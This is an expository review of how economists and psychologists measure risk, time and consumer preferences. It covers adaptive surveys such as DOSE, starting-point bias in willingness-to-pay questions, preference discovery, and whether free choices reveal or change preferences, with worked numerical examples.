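In spring 2015, 2,000 American adults answered ten DOSE questions about risk and ten about delay in an online survey by the polling company YouGov. They also filled in price lists. The choices involved real money, and participants earned $9 on average. About six months later, 1,465 of them took the survey again.

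| Measure | DOSE | Price lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation between the two surveys, risk aversion | 0.45 | 0.29 and 0.26 |
| Correlation between the two surveys, patience | 0.47 | 0.28 and 0.20 |
| Correlation of risk aversion with cognitive ability | −0.21 | −0.04 |
| Correlation of patience with cognitive ability | 0.18 | 0.17 |

DOSE was also faster than the price lists. The median respondent spent 115 seconds on its ten risk questions and 107 on its ten delay questions, but 259 seconds reading the price-list instructions and completing the first list.

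People who scored higher on nine reasoning puzzles were less risk-averse according to DOSE, but the price lists showed almost no relationship. Chapman and colleagues attribute the difference to error in the price lists. Among people whose DOSE answers were more consistent than the median, the price lists showed the relationship too. For patience, however, the two methods showed nearly the same relationship even without this restriction.

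Random error lowers the correlation between the surveys even if nobody's preferences change, so the observed correlation of 0.45 does not by itself measure how stable the preferences were. In the simulations, estimates of risk aversion from ten DOSE questions had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the true values. If errors are independent, two such estimates of an unchanging preference should correlate at about $0.66^2$, or 0.44. Perfectly stable preferences would therefore produce roughly the observed correlation.

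The same calculation gives a different result for loss aversion. In the simulations, the correlation between estimated and true loss aversion was 0.86, so stable preferences should give a retest correlation of about 0.74, but the correlation in the survey was 0.40. Either attitudes to losses changed over six months, or the public made more errors than the students on whom Chapman and colleagues modelled their simulated people. We can't tell which from the retest figures alone.

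Retest correlations can also overstate how well a method works. Someone who always switches at the last row of a price list will look perfectly stable, although their answers are a poor measure of how much they dislike risk.

In the DOSE data, acceptance of lotteries with losses fell at first as their average payoff got worse, as one would expect, but rose again for the very worst ones. This happened because of selection, since DOSE offered the worst lotteries only to people who had already accepted other bad ones. An analyst who looked only at the acceptance rates might wrongly conclude that people like very bad lotteries.

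### Related methods and what they can guarantee

In *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, Toubia, Johnson and colleagues (2013) drew on an early draft of the DOSE paper to develop a very similar method called DEEP. DEEP also allows for errors and adapts its questions to each person. It estimates preferences hierarchically, using information about the whole group to supplement each person's few answers.

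A third method, BACE, uses the same information criterion as DOSE. Drake, Payró and colleagues prove in *Bayesian Adaptive Choice Experiments* that it converges under certain conditions, and faster than methods with random menus. When subjects make no errors, it converges at the highest possible rate.

Any proof of this kind must assume that the prior gives the true preferences some probability, since Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. It must also assume that the available menus produce different answers under different preferences. For menus that do not adapt, Chambers and colleagues use a condition called local strictness: whenever one option is at least as good as another, there are options arbitrarily close to the two for which the preference is strict. This excludes a subject who is indifferent among all options.

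DOSE selects each question without taking later questions into account. Kujala (2016), in *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation*, shows that if the probability model is smooth enough, this approach leaves as little uncertainty as any strategy could in the limit of many questions. A ten-question survey may be far from that limit.

Drake and colleagues also point out that pooling people who differ in consistency biases estimates. Suppose half the workers in a firm value flexible hours at $2 a day and rarely make mistakes ($\mu = 2$), while the other half value them at $6 and answer almost at random ($\mu = 0.1$). The average value is $4, but only 28% would buy at that price, because nearly all of the first group refuse and the second group splits almost evenly. Purchases reach 50% only at about $2.20, so an analyst who fits a single logit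 curve to everyone will greatly underestimate the average. An adaptive survey can avoid this bias by estimating each worker's $\mu$ separately.

### When the assumed model is wrong

The convergence results all assume that the choice model is correct. If it is wrong, an adaptive design may never include the question that would reveal the mistake, because the program selects questions by how informative they would be if the model were correct.

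A person may be risk-neutral about lotteries for $1 but risk-averse about lotteries for $10. DOSE's formula doesn't allow this, since it applies one $\rho$ to all amounts. In the earlier example, offering $3.50 against the $10 lottery yielded 0.32 bits of information. The best question about a $1 lottery yields only about 0.01 bits, because small sums produce small differences in value, for which the logit formula predicts nearly random answers. The program therefore keeps asking about $10 and settles on $\rho = 0.5$. It will predict that this person values a 50% chance of $1 at 25 cents, when the correct value is 50 cents. Random questions would have included some small lotteries and revealed the error.

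Chapman and colleagues reply that a researcher can always fit a different model to the answers afterwards. To test this, they had their simulated people choose according to the power function $x^\rho$, while DOSE picked the questions using an exponential utility function. The estimates of risk aversion still had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the true values, compared with 0.79 when DOSE used the power function. For loss aversion, the correlation was 0.90 with either function. Refitting the answers with the power function recovered the lost accuracy.

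They did the same with the survey. Their most surprising finding was that 53% of Americans were loss-tolerant, when earlier laboratory studies had found only 13–30%. The share stayed between 46% and 53% when they used the exponential function or separate curves for gains and losses. They also tried using the $10 each respondent received at the start as the reference point for gains and losses. This version predicted 48% of the choices, compared with 88% for the main one.

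Loss tolerance also shows up directly in the choices, since many people accepted even-odds bets in which they could lose more than they could win. DOSE itself does not seem to produce loss tolerance, because only 10% of 439 people from laboratory studies that used DOSE were loss-tolerant.

This is good evidence for the finding about losses, but it addresses only part of the objection. The power and exponential functions are both smooth curves, so swapping them is a mild mistake. Refitting can also use only the answers that the original design collected. Chapman and colleagues gave every DOSE lottery 50:50 odds to avoid distortions in how people perceive probabilities, so an analyst cannot tell from the data whether someone overrates a 1% chance, whatever model they fit.

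When researchers doubt the model, they can design the questions to test it. *Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)* (2020) does this for six theories of risky choice. It groups each theory with the noisy answers that theory could produce, and looks for questions that separate the groups. This protects against choosing the wrong theory of the six, but not against the possibility that none of them is right. Adding some random questions to an adaptive survey gives broader protection, but makes the estimates less precise if the model is right.

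### Menus that a design cannot skip

Researchers can sometimes work out which questions a design must include without assuming a utility function. Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, considers a researcher who wants to sort people into types, such as "prefers A to all other products", without learning anything else about their rankings. Kumar assumes that each subject has a fixed ranking and never makes mistakes, and calls a set of types identifiable if some collection of menus reveals each person's type and nothing more.

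Suppose a company sells products A, B and C, and people can also buy nothing. To learn each person's favourite option, the company needs one menu containing all four. To learn which products each person finds acceptable, meaning better than nothing, it needs three menus, each offering one product or nothing. Kumar proves that whenever a set of types is identifiable, one smallest collection of menus identifies it, and every other collection that works contains those menus plus unnecessary ones.

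Now suppose the company wants to learn each person's two best acceptable products, but not their order. No collection of menus can reveal exactly this. Among people who find products A, B and C all acceptable, someone who ranks them A, B, C has a different top two from someone who ranks them A, C, B, so some menu must separate these two people. That menu must contain B and C but not A, since both would pick A if they could. But the same menu also separates someone who ranks the products B, C, A from someone who ranks them C, B, A, so it reveals the order of their top two, which the company did not want to learn.

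More generally, Kumar considers shortlists that treat all products alike, contain only acceptable ones, and include every product the person prefers to one on the list. If a shortlist must also contain at least one product whenever any is acceptable, only the favourite and the full acceptable set are identifiable.

A company that doesn't mind learning more than it needs can ask extra questions, but leaving out a necessary menu is worse. If an adaptive survey never offers C against buying nothing because its model already predicts a refusal, the other two menus cannot show whether C is acceptable, and the survey will report the model's prediction as a measurement.

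### Noise that looks like unstable preferences

Measuring the same preference in two ways and comparing the results seems like a good test of whether it is stable. For decades, experiments have found that people choose a safe option over a risky one more often than their stated valuations would suggest. Some psychologists concluded that people have no stable preferences and instead construct preferences to suit the question.

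O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that stable preferences can produce the same pattern. Suppose everyone in a group slightly prefers the safe option. If they make few errors when choosing, 90% might choose it, but if they make more errors when stating valuations, perhaps only 60% will value it more highly. The 30-point gap comes entirely from the difference in noise. For one person with a stable preference, the basic version of their model requires only that the probability of choosing the safe option and the probability of valuing it more highly fall on the same side of 50%.

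In a group whose members differ in both preferences and noise, even more combinations are possible. O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which pairs of percentages stable preferences could produce, and compared these with the results of 747 experiments. Choices looked more cautious than valuations in 70–80% of the experiments. Yet even under the strictest assumptions about noise and heterogeneity, 80–90% of the experiments were statistically consistent with stable preferences.

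That is weak evidence for stability, because the test is easy to pass. Even under the strictest assumptions, stable preferences could produce half of all possible pairs of percentages. Some of the experiments had recorded choices and valuations from the same people, which allowed a sharper test. Assuming that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, the researchers rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groups of data. Choices were more cautious than valuations in about half of the groups and less cautious in the rest.

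The rejections could mean that preferences change with the method of measurement, or that the assumption of a normal distribution is wrong. O'Donoghue and colleagues stress that every test of stability has this problem, because predicting what stable preferences would look like requires assumptions about noise and heterogeneity. For example, the earlier calculation for DOSE relied on the assumption that a person's errors in the two surveys were independent and as large as those in the simulation.

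### Answering the same question many times

Asking the same question again with the same method shows the noise more directly. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how many people depended on them. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled to make them harder to recognise.

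The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers that favored the patient they chose more often, so the minimum is 50%. In the larger study, with 52 people in the analysis, stability was over 99% for three easy cases and 86–88% for three controversial ones. At 86%, two answers by the same person to the same question will disagree 24% of the time. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time in all six cases.

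Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. In the controversial cases, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 in one case). A person's answers also varied more when the two patients scored almost equally on that person's priorities, which the researchers had estimated from all of the person's choices. The logit formula predicts this greater variation even if the priorities never change.

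Boerstler and colleagues suspect that people may also have changed how they decided. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, predictions from two models of the same person matched 80% of the time on average, not much more than the 73% for models of different people. For an artificial subject who always followed the same rules, the figure was 89%. But the artificial subject made no errors, and random errors would have lowered its figure even though its rules never changed. A fairer comparison would use an artificial subject that made errors as often as the participants did.

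As adaptive methods narrow down a person's preferences, they tend to concentrate their questions on close choices, where reversals are more likely. An adaptive survey can therefore record more reversals than a fixed survey of the same people, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

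## Follow-up price questions and the pull of the first price

Governments often want to know how much people value things that nobody sells, such as a cleaner lake or a protected forest. In a method called contingent valuation, researchers describe the improvement in a survey and ask respondents whether they would pay a certain price for it. A single answer reveals little, since a person who agrees to pay $60 might also be willing to pay $65 or $600.

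The double-bounded question adds one adaptive step. People who accept the first price get a higher one, and people who refuse it get a lower one. Someone who refuses $60 but accepts $45 should have a value between the two. Hanemann, Loomis and Kanninen proved that in large samples, adding the follow-up question gives more precise estimates than asking each person one question (*Statistical Efficiency of Double-Bounded Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation*, 1991). For example, suppose people's values follow a normal distribution with a known spread, the first price equals the average value, and the follow-up prices are about one standard deviation above and below it. Then asking 100 people two questions gives as precise an estimate of the average as asking 139 people one.

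The gain from a follow-up question depends on the respondent using the same value for both answers. *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire* found that the two values are highly correlated but not identical, and that treating them as identical can severely distort the results.

### The second answer as a weighted average

One explanation is starting-point bias, a form of carry-over in which the first price pulls the person's value towards itself. Herriges and Shogren (1996), in *Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous Choice Valuation with Follow-Up Questioning*, modelled it as a weighted average. If $v$ is the person's value before the survey and $B_1$ is the first price, the second answer depends on

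$$v' = (1-\gamma)\,v + \gamma B_1,$$

where the weight $\gamma$ lies between 0 (no pull) and 1 (the first price replaces the prior value entirely).

For example, a person with a prior value of $40 sees a first price of $60 and gives that price a weight of 0.3. The person refuses $60, and the value they use for the second answer becomes $0.7 \times 40 + 0.3 \times 60 = 46$. If the follow-up price is $45, the person accepts it, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the prior value was between $45 and $60.

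An analyst who knew the weight could correct for this. The person accepts a second price $B_2$ whenever $v'$ is at least $B_2$, which means whenever

$$v \ge \frac{B_2 - \gamma B_1}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here the threshold is $(45-18)/0.7$, or about $38.60, so the two answers place the prior value between $38.60 and $60, a range of about $21 instead of $15. Alberini, Veronesi and Cooper (2005), in *Detecting Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous-Choice Contingent Valuation Surveys*, explain that a larger weight widens the range further, so the second answer provides less information about the prior value. Flachaire and Hollard (2006), in *Controlling Starting-Point Bias in Double-Bounded Contingent Valuation Surveys*, report that earlier researchers who corrected for such effects lost all the precision gained from the second question, and propose a correction that keeps some of it.

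Ignoring the pull does not always bias the average. In Herriges and Shogren's simulations, the estimated average stayed correct, but people's values looked more alike than they were. Alberini and colleagues point out that the average stayed correct because the first prices were, on average, about equal to the average value. If the average value had been $40 and the average first price $60, a weight of 0.3 on the first price would have raised the average value behind the second answers to $46. *Implications of Bid Design and Willingness-To-Pay Distribution for Starting Point Bias* finds that a balanced, symmetric set of prices can keep the errors small even when the pull is very strong. But researchers need a fair idea of people's values beforehand to choose such prices.

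### Randomising the first price

A survey that gives everyone the same first price cannot separate the weight from the prior values. Suppose people hear a first price of $60, then name the most they would pay, and their answers average $46. An average prior value of $40 with a weight of 0.3 would produce that result, but so would $46 with a weight of 0 or $32 with a weight of 0.5. A larger sample would not help, because all three combinations predict the same average.

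Now suppose the researchers give a random half of the sample a first price of $20 instead. With a prior average of $40 and a weight of 0.3, this group's average answer is $34. Random assignment makes the two groups' prior values equal on average, so the $12 gap between their answers comes from the $40 gap between the first prices. Dividing $12 by $40 gives the weight of 0.3, and solving the formula for $v$ then gives the prior average of $40.

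Yes-or-no answers make this harder, because the analyst usually has to assume a shape for the distribution of values. Alberini and colleagues simulated a common test for starting-point bias, which checks whether estimated values differ between groups that saw different sets of prices. The test often failed to detect real bias, and it often gave false positives when the analyst had assumed the wrong distribution.

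In *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay for Health*, Burone and Leitner (2025) randomised the first price. About 1,200 people in Spain chose between their current life and a life in perfect health with less to spend. The first offer cut their spending by 12.5%, 25% or 50%, and the second offer depended on their answer. Finally, people gave an exact value, which could be any amount, even one that contradicted their earlier choices.

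All three groups could show whether they would give up more than 25%. The share who indicated that they would was 46% among those who started at 12.5%, 60% among those who started at 25%, and 69% among those who started at 50%. This comparison rules out the possibility that everyone answered correctly from a fixed value, without any assumption about how values are distributed.

But this does not show that the first price pulled anyone's value, because some people may simply tend to agree. *Models for Anchoring and Acquiescence Bias in Consumption Data* (Van Soest and Hurd, 2004) studies this habit, known as yea-saying, in a survey that asked older Americans whether their household had spent at least a certain amount in the past month. It estimates that 17% of people answered yes automatically to the first question. Herriges and Shogren's model cannot explain mistakes in the first answer,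 because a weighted average of the prior value and the first price is always on the same side of that price as the prior value.

Yea-saying could also produce the Spanish pattern. Suppose people would give up almost nothing for perfect health but have a 17% chance of automatically saying yes to each question, independently of their other answers. Those who start at 12.5% must say yes twice to appear willing to give up more than 25%, which happens 3% of the time. Those who start at 25% need one yes (17%), and those who start at 50% also need one but have two chances to say it (31%).

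The exact amounts are therefore better evidence of a pull. Fewer than 20% of the people who started at 12.5% named an amount above 40% of their spending, compared with about half of those who started at 50%. The two groups' average answers differed by 16.5 percentage points, or 0.44 of the difference between their first offers. Burone and Leitner's own estimates of the weight range from 0.30 to 0.43, depending on the model.

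The second price is harder to study because it depends on the person's first answer. In a simple regression, the second price had a weight of 0.47 and the first price almost none. But people with high values tend to accept the first price and are then offered a higher one, so the second price would be correlated with high values even if it had no effect on them. Burone and Leitner tried to correct for this using factors that seemed to affect the first answer but not the value, such as whether the person was using a phone or a laptop. The second price's weight fell to 0.10 with a standard error of 0.19, which is too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect.

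According to Burone and Leitner, Herriges and Shogren applied their own method to a survey in Iowa and estimated a weight of 0.36 for recreational visitors, but found no evidence of a pull for local residents. Later environmental studies estimated weights between 0.54 and 0.65. The residents may have known better what the improvement was worth to them, which would fit the idea that the first price pulls uncertain people more. In one of Burone and Leitner's models, people with a university education and people who could clearly imagine the choice also reacted less to a high first price, but these differences did not appear in another model.

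A second price may also change what people think they are buying. Alberini and colleagues describe how people may suspect that a government offering a lower price after a refusal has scaled down the project. Jennings, Rust and colleagues (2010) allowed for this in *Testing heterogeneous anchoring and shift effect in double-bounded models* by adding a constant shift to the weighted average. They asked 293 recreational fishers in Tasmania whether they would still have gone on their last trip at a higher cost, with first amounts randomised between $10 and $60. They found consistent evidence that the first amount pulled the second answer towards it, but mixed evidence of a shift.

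### Does a prior value exist?

Recovering a prior value of $40 assumes that the person had one. An average weight of 0.3 can mean that everyone moves 30% of the way towards the first price, or that 70% of people ignore it and 30% have no value of their own and simply adopt it. Both explanations give an average of $46 in the earlier example. The full spread of answers can help tell them apart, because people who adopt the first price will pile up exactly on it. Burone and Leitner found such a peak at 12.5% for people who started there and a large one at 50% for those who started at 50%. They doubt that a "true" value exists independently of how one asks.

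A first price might also influence people for a good reason. Someone who has no idea what protecting a wetland costs could treat $60 as a hint from experts. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) ruled this out in *Coherent Arbitrariness* by using obviously meaningless prices. They asked students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students with digits in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while the bottom fifth offered $16. The two groups' digits differed by about 80, so the weight was roughly 0.5, although it was smaller for the other five products.

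The students still agreed on which products were worth more, and nearly all of them valued the keyboard above a trackball. The authors concluded that people's first valuation can be largely arbitrary, while their later valuations are consistent with it. In another experiment, they asked one group of people whether they would listen to an unpleasant noise again for 10 cents, and asked another group the same question about 50 cents. Over a series of noises, the first group then demanded about 40 cents on average and the second about 60, so the first price again had a weight of 0.5. Both groups asked for more money when the noise lasted longer. An analyst who saw only one group would find orderly preferences and have no reason to suspect that their overall level depended on the first question.

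Later researchers found weaker effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found very little pull when they repeated the test with ordinary goods, and none with lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) found a smaller gap than the original when they repeated the noise experiment. A weight of 0.5 is therefore probably too high for meaningless prices. The sizeable weights in valuation surveys are consistent with this, because people in those surveys are often unsure of their values and could reasonably think the first price informative.

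### The discovered preference hypothesis

In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed a different explanation for unstable answers, the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people already have preferences but have to discover them. According to the summary in *Experimental methods* (Caferra, Morone and Pierno, 2025), people choose erratically at first when a task is unfamiliar, then more consistently as they learn what they want through incentives and feedback.

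The two accounts disagree about which answers an analyst should trust. In Herriges and Shogren's model, the first price biases the second answer but not the first. If Plott is right, the early answers are the least reliable, and an analyst who drops the later ones loses the best data.

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, studied what such learning would look like. They gave 646 people money to spend on imaginary fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Each fruit was worth a fixed number of points, which the researchers converted into real money. Participants began with only a rough guess of each fruit's value and learned the true value when they bought one unit. They could also always buy bread, which had a known value of 65 points.

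At first, only 42–43% of participants chose the bundle that looked best given what they knew. By the last round, this had risen to 65% in the 10-round version and 69% in the 20-round version. Once people had made enough choices for a reversal to be possible, they also reversed themselves less often as the game went on. Their choices were therefore unstable at first and became more consistent, even though their underlying values never changed.

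But their choices could settle before they had learned everything. Three quarters of the people in the 20-round version tried nothing new in the last five rounds, yet only half had tried every good by the end. Suppose one fruit is worth 70 points and another 80, but the starting guesses are 75 and 55. A cautious buyer will try the first, find it better than bread, and may never try the second. If so, the buyer will consistently choose the worse fruit, and an analyst will record a stable preference for it. People ended up too pessimistic on average, because they corrected high guesses by buying but left many low guesses untested. After 20 rounds, they underestimated the fruits they had not tried by about 15 points.

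The experiment shows that stable choices are poor evidence that a person has finished discovering their preferences. An adaptive survey could make this problem worse by dropping options that the person rejected early on. The experiment cannot show that people have undiscovered preferences about real goods, since the researchers supplied the values.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

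People's choices can become more consistent whether they are discovering a preference or sticking to an arbitrary one. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) had 84 students read about, listen to or choose between annoying noises that came with different payments. Preferences stabilised fastest among students who had to make difficult trade-offs. These students may have discovered what they liked, or they may have built a preference and stuck to it, since choosing may itself change preferences.

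Comparing average answers before and after practice is not much better, because discovery doesn't have to move everyone in the same direction. Caferra and colleagues had 97 students make risky choices before and after 24 practice rounds with dice. Three of the four methods showed no systematic change, and the fourth showed a borderline shift towards more risk. But some students may have learned that they liked risk more than they had thought, and others that they liked it less.

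A better test would randomly assign people to two groups with different first prices and track the gap between the groups' average answers. In the earlier example, first prices of $60 and $20 led to average answers of $46 and $34. If people have a preference to discover, the gap should shrink towards zero as they gain experience with the good. If the first answer created the preference, the gap should stay near $12, even though each person's answers are consistent with one another.

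Both groups would need to see the same later prices, because an adaptive survey would keep showing higher prices to the people who started high, and that alone could maintain the gap. Everyone would also have to try the good, since people cannot discover a preference for something they avoid. A second pair of groups, started at the same two prices, should wait equally long without trying the good, because the gap could also shrink as people forget the first price.

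The noise experiment met part of this standard, because everyone kept hearing the noises and the two groups still demanded different amounts. That favours arbitrariness over quick discovery, but the replication found a smaller gap, so it is unclear how large a difference needs explaining.

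## Free-choice experiments: do choices reveal preferences or change them?

People's own earlier choices may steer them, just as a first price set by an experimenter can. Someone who picks a toaster over a radio and later rates the toaster higher may have preferred it all along or come to like it more because they chose it. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tried to tell these explanations apart with the free-choice paradigm, in which people rate several items, choose between two of them, and then rate them all again.

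### Brehm's experiment

The method comes from Brehm's *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956). Brehm showed 225 female students eight products worth about $15 to $30 each, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio. Each student rated the products from 1 to 8 and then, in most conditions, chose one of two as payment for taking part. Brehm told the students that the pair was random, but selected it using their ratings. Some students chose between products they had rated almost equally, and others between products two or three points apart.

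Among students who chose between products they had rated similarly and read nothing new about them, the chosen product's rating rose by 0.20 points on average and the rejected one's fell by 0.66. The gap between them widened by 0.86 points, compared with 0.47 for products whose initial ratings were further apart. Psychologists call this widening the spreading of alternatives. After Brehm corrected for the tendency of extreme ratings to move back towards the average, students who received a product as a gift, without choosing it, showed no increase in liking for it.

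Brehm was testing Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their thoughts conflict with what they have done. A student who takes the toaster gives up the good points of the radio, and can ease the discomfort by thinking better of the toaster or worse of the radio. The discomfort should be greatest when the two products are almost equally attractive, which fits Brehm's results. Dozens of later studies also found spreading.

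### How stable tastes produce the same result

More than fifty years later, Chen and Risen (2010) pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that spreading can occur even if nobody's tastes change. Ratings contain errors, and a choice gives new information about what the person liked all along.

Suppose a student rates the toaster and the radio both at 5, but each is truly worth either 4 or 6 to her, with equal chance. She then picks whichever is worth more:

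| True value of toaster | True value of radio | Value of chosen item | Value of rejected item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Average** | | **5.5** | **4.5** |

If the errors in the student's second ratings average zero, she will rate the chosen item 5.5 on average and the rejected one 4.5. She rated both items 5 the first time, so a one-point gap has appeared even though her tastes haven't changed.

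The artefact also produces more spreading after close choices than after easy ones, as dissonance theory predicts. When someone has rated one item far above another, their choice is predictable and adds little information. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people with fixed tastes and found clear spreading for items with equal first ratings, but almost none for items that started far apart.

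Comparing choosers with people who never chose does not solve the problem if the analyst excludes some of the choosers, as Brehm did with 48 students who had picked the product they rated lower. Suppose everyone rates the toaster one point above the radio, but half the students truly prefer it by two points and the other half are indifferent. The average true gap is one point, so a control group that only rates the products twice will show no spreading. Among the choosers, the indifferent students pick the radio half the time. Excluding those students removes a quarter of the choosers and raises the average true gap to 1.33 points, so the remaining choosers will seem to have moved towards the toaster.

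Brehm checked the excluded students and found that their ratings had, if anything, also moved in favour of what they chose. But stable tastes would produce this shift too. In the example, the excluded students are indifferent, so the radio they picked closes the whole one-point gap in the second rating.

The same mistake can occur when the outcome is another choice. Chen and Risen discuss a study in which four-year-olds chose between two of three stickers they had seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected sticker and the third one. Only 37% picked the rejected sticker, and the researchers compared that figure with 50%. But a child who prefers A to B must rank the stickers ABC, ACB or CAB, and C ranks above B in two of those three. If all rankings were equally likely to begin with, children with fixed tastes would pick the rejected sticker a third of the time, so 37% is no evidence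 that rejecting it made them like it less.

### A control group that chooses last

To measure the artefact, Chen and Risen varied when people made their choice. In their first study, 80 students ranked fifteen art prints, and each later chose between the prints they had initially ranked 7th and 9th. Half chose before ranking the prints again, and half chose afterwards. The second group's choice could not have influenced their rankings, because they had already completed both.

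Prints still moved apart by 1.75 ranks in the group that chose last, compared with 2.20 in the group that chose between the rankings. The difference was far from statistically significant. But the students had made twelve choices for a single poster, so perhaps they had little reason to justify any one of them. In a second study, 100 students expected to receive the print they picked. The spread was 0.94 ranks for those who chose last and 1.94 for those who chose between the rankings, a difference just short of significance ($p = 0.06$). The artefact therefore accounted for about four fifths of the spread in the first study and half in the second, where choosing may also have had a real effect.

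Chen and Risen also offered a proof that stable tastes and imperfect ratings must produce positive spreading. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof is wrong. It assumes that if someone's first ratings differ by two points, their second ratings will also differ by two points on average. But the experimenter selected the pair because of that gap, and part of the gap may be rating error.

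For example, suppose the toaster is truly worth 6 to a student and the radio 5, but she first rates them 7 and 5. When she rates them again, the toaster will lead by one point on average. If students like her pick the toaster 90% of the time, then in those cases the chosen item's lead shrinks from two points to one on average. In the other 10%, the chosen radio goes from two points behind to one point behind. The average spread is $0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 1 = -0.8$, so the items move closer together.

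Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove a narrower theorem, for items with equal first ratings. Spreading between such items must be positive on average even if tastes are stable, provided that equal ratings do not guarantee equal liking and that errors in the ratings and the choice are independent. When the first ratings differ, the artefact can be positive or negative. Alós-Ferrer and Shi conclude that decades of consistently positive results probably reflect some real change in preferences, since the artefact alone should sometimes have produced negative results.

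That argument is weaker than it looks, because dissonance researchers prefer close pairs, for which the artefact tends to be positive. It was also positive in Chen and Risen's own control groups, where the prints started two ranks apart. Those control groups measure the artefact directly, whatever its sign, so the error in the proof doesn't affect them.

### Pólya's urn

Better ratings would not remove the underlying problem, which also arises when researchers record only repeated choices. Suppose many people choose between tea and coffee every morning. One explanation is habit, which we can model with an urn introduced by the mathematician George Pólya. *Contagion Source Detection in Epidemic and Infodemic Outbreaks* (2023) describes this urn as a model of "rich get richer" processes.

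Everyone starts with one tea ball and one coffee ball. Each morning they draw a ball at random, have that drink, and return the ball along with a new one of the same kind. Someone who draws tea on the first day then has two tea balls and one coffee ball, so their chance of drawing tea on the second day is 2/3.

Under the other explanation, choosing does not change preferences. Each person has a fixed probability $p$ of choosing tea, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population. The chance of having tea on both of the first two days is the average of $p^2$, which is 1/3, and the chance of having coffee on both is also 1/3. Two thirds of people therefore repeat their first choice, the same fraction as with the urn.

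The two explanations agree about longer sequences too. Take any sequence of $n$ choices that includes $k$ teas. In the urn, the total number of balls goes from 2 at the first draw to $n+1$ at the last. The number of tea balls is 1 at the first tea choice, 2 at the second, and so on up to $k$, and the coffee balls go from 1 to $n-k$ in the same way. Multiplying the probabilities of the draws gives

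$$P(\text{sequence}) = \frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}.$$

With fixed tastes, a person with probability $p$ produces the sequence with probability $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$, and averaging over the population gives

$$\int_0^1 p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,dp = \frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}.$$

For example, the sequence tea, tea, coffee has probability $\frac12 \times \frac23 \times \frac14 = \frac1{12}$ in the urn, and the integral also gives $\frac1{12}$.

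Following individuals for years would not show whether their choices reveal preferences or change them. Someone who settles into having tea 70% of the time may always have had that preference, or may have started out indifferent and had tea by chance on several early mornings. After $k$ teas in $n$ choices, both explanations give a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ that the next choice is tea. Because they predict the same answer after every possible history, the starting preference is not identified, even if the experimenter uses earlier answers to decide whether to ask again.

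Other urns also have a fixed-taste equivalent. *Curing Epidemics on Networks using a Polya Contagion Model* (2017) gives the general result. If the urn starts with $R$ red and $B$ black balls and gains $\Delta$ balls per draw, the long-run share of red follows a beta distribution with parameters $R/\Delta$ and $B/\Delta$. With ten balls of each kind and one added per draw, the equivalent population has tastes clustered around 50%, and the chance of repeating the first choice drops to 11/21, or 52%, so a weak habit can't be distinguished from small differences in taste.

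In all these cases the order of the choices carries no information, since tea, tea, coffee is as likely as coffee, tea, tea. Real data can violate this. Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024), in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, analysed 210 snack choices from each of 30 people, with some pairs appearing twice. People were more likely to repeat their choice if the pair came back soon than if it came back much later. Fixed tastes cannot explain this, so the values must have changed during the session. But they might have changed because of the choices in between, or because of something else, such as growing hunger.

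Zylberberg and colleagues fitted a model that raises the value of the chosen snack and lowers that of the rejected one after every choice. The best-fitting change averaged $0.18, for snacks that people had priced between $0 and $3. The updated values predicted choices better than the original prices did. But part of the $0.18 could come from correcting errors in those prices. Someone who underpriced pretzels at the start will pick them more often than that price predicts, and the model will raise their value each time, even if the person likes them no more than before.

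### Imposing the first choice

Randomising the first choice can separate habit from fixed tastes, as with carry-over in conjoint surveys. Suppose a coin toss gives each person tea or coffee on the first morning, and everyone chooses freely on the second. If having tea adds a tea ball to a person's urn even when the tea was assigned, two thirds of the people who got tea will choose it again, compared with half if tastes are fixed.

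A result of one half would still be hard to interpret, because people may ignore a choice they know somebody else made for them. Experimenters therefore try to make an imposed choice feel like a free one.

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) showed 40 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. For three of six target pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly hand over the face the person had rejected. People then explained why they preferred the face in their hand, and noticed only about a third of the swaps. When they saw the pairs again, they picked their original choice 93% of the time if there had been no swap, but only 57% of the time after a swap.

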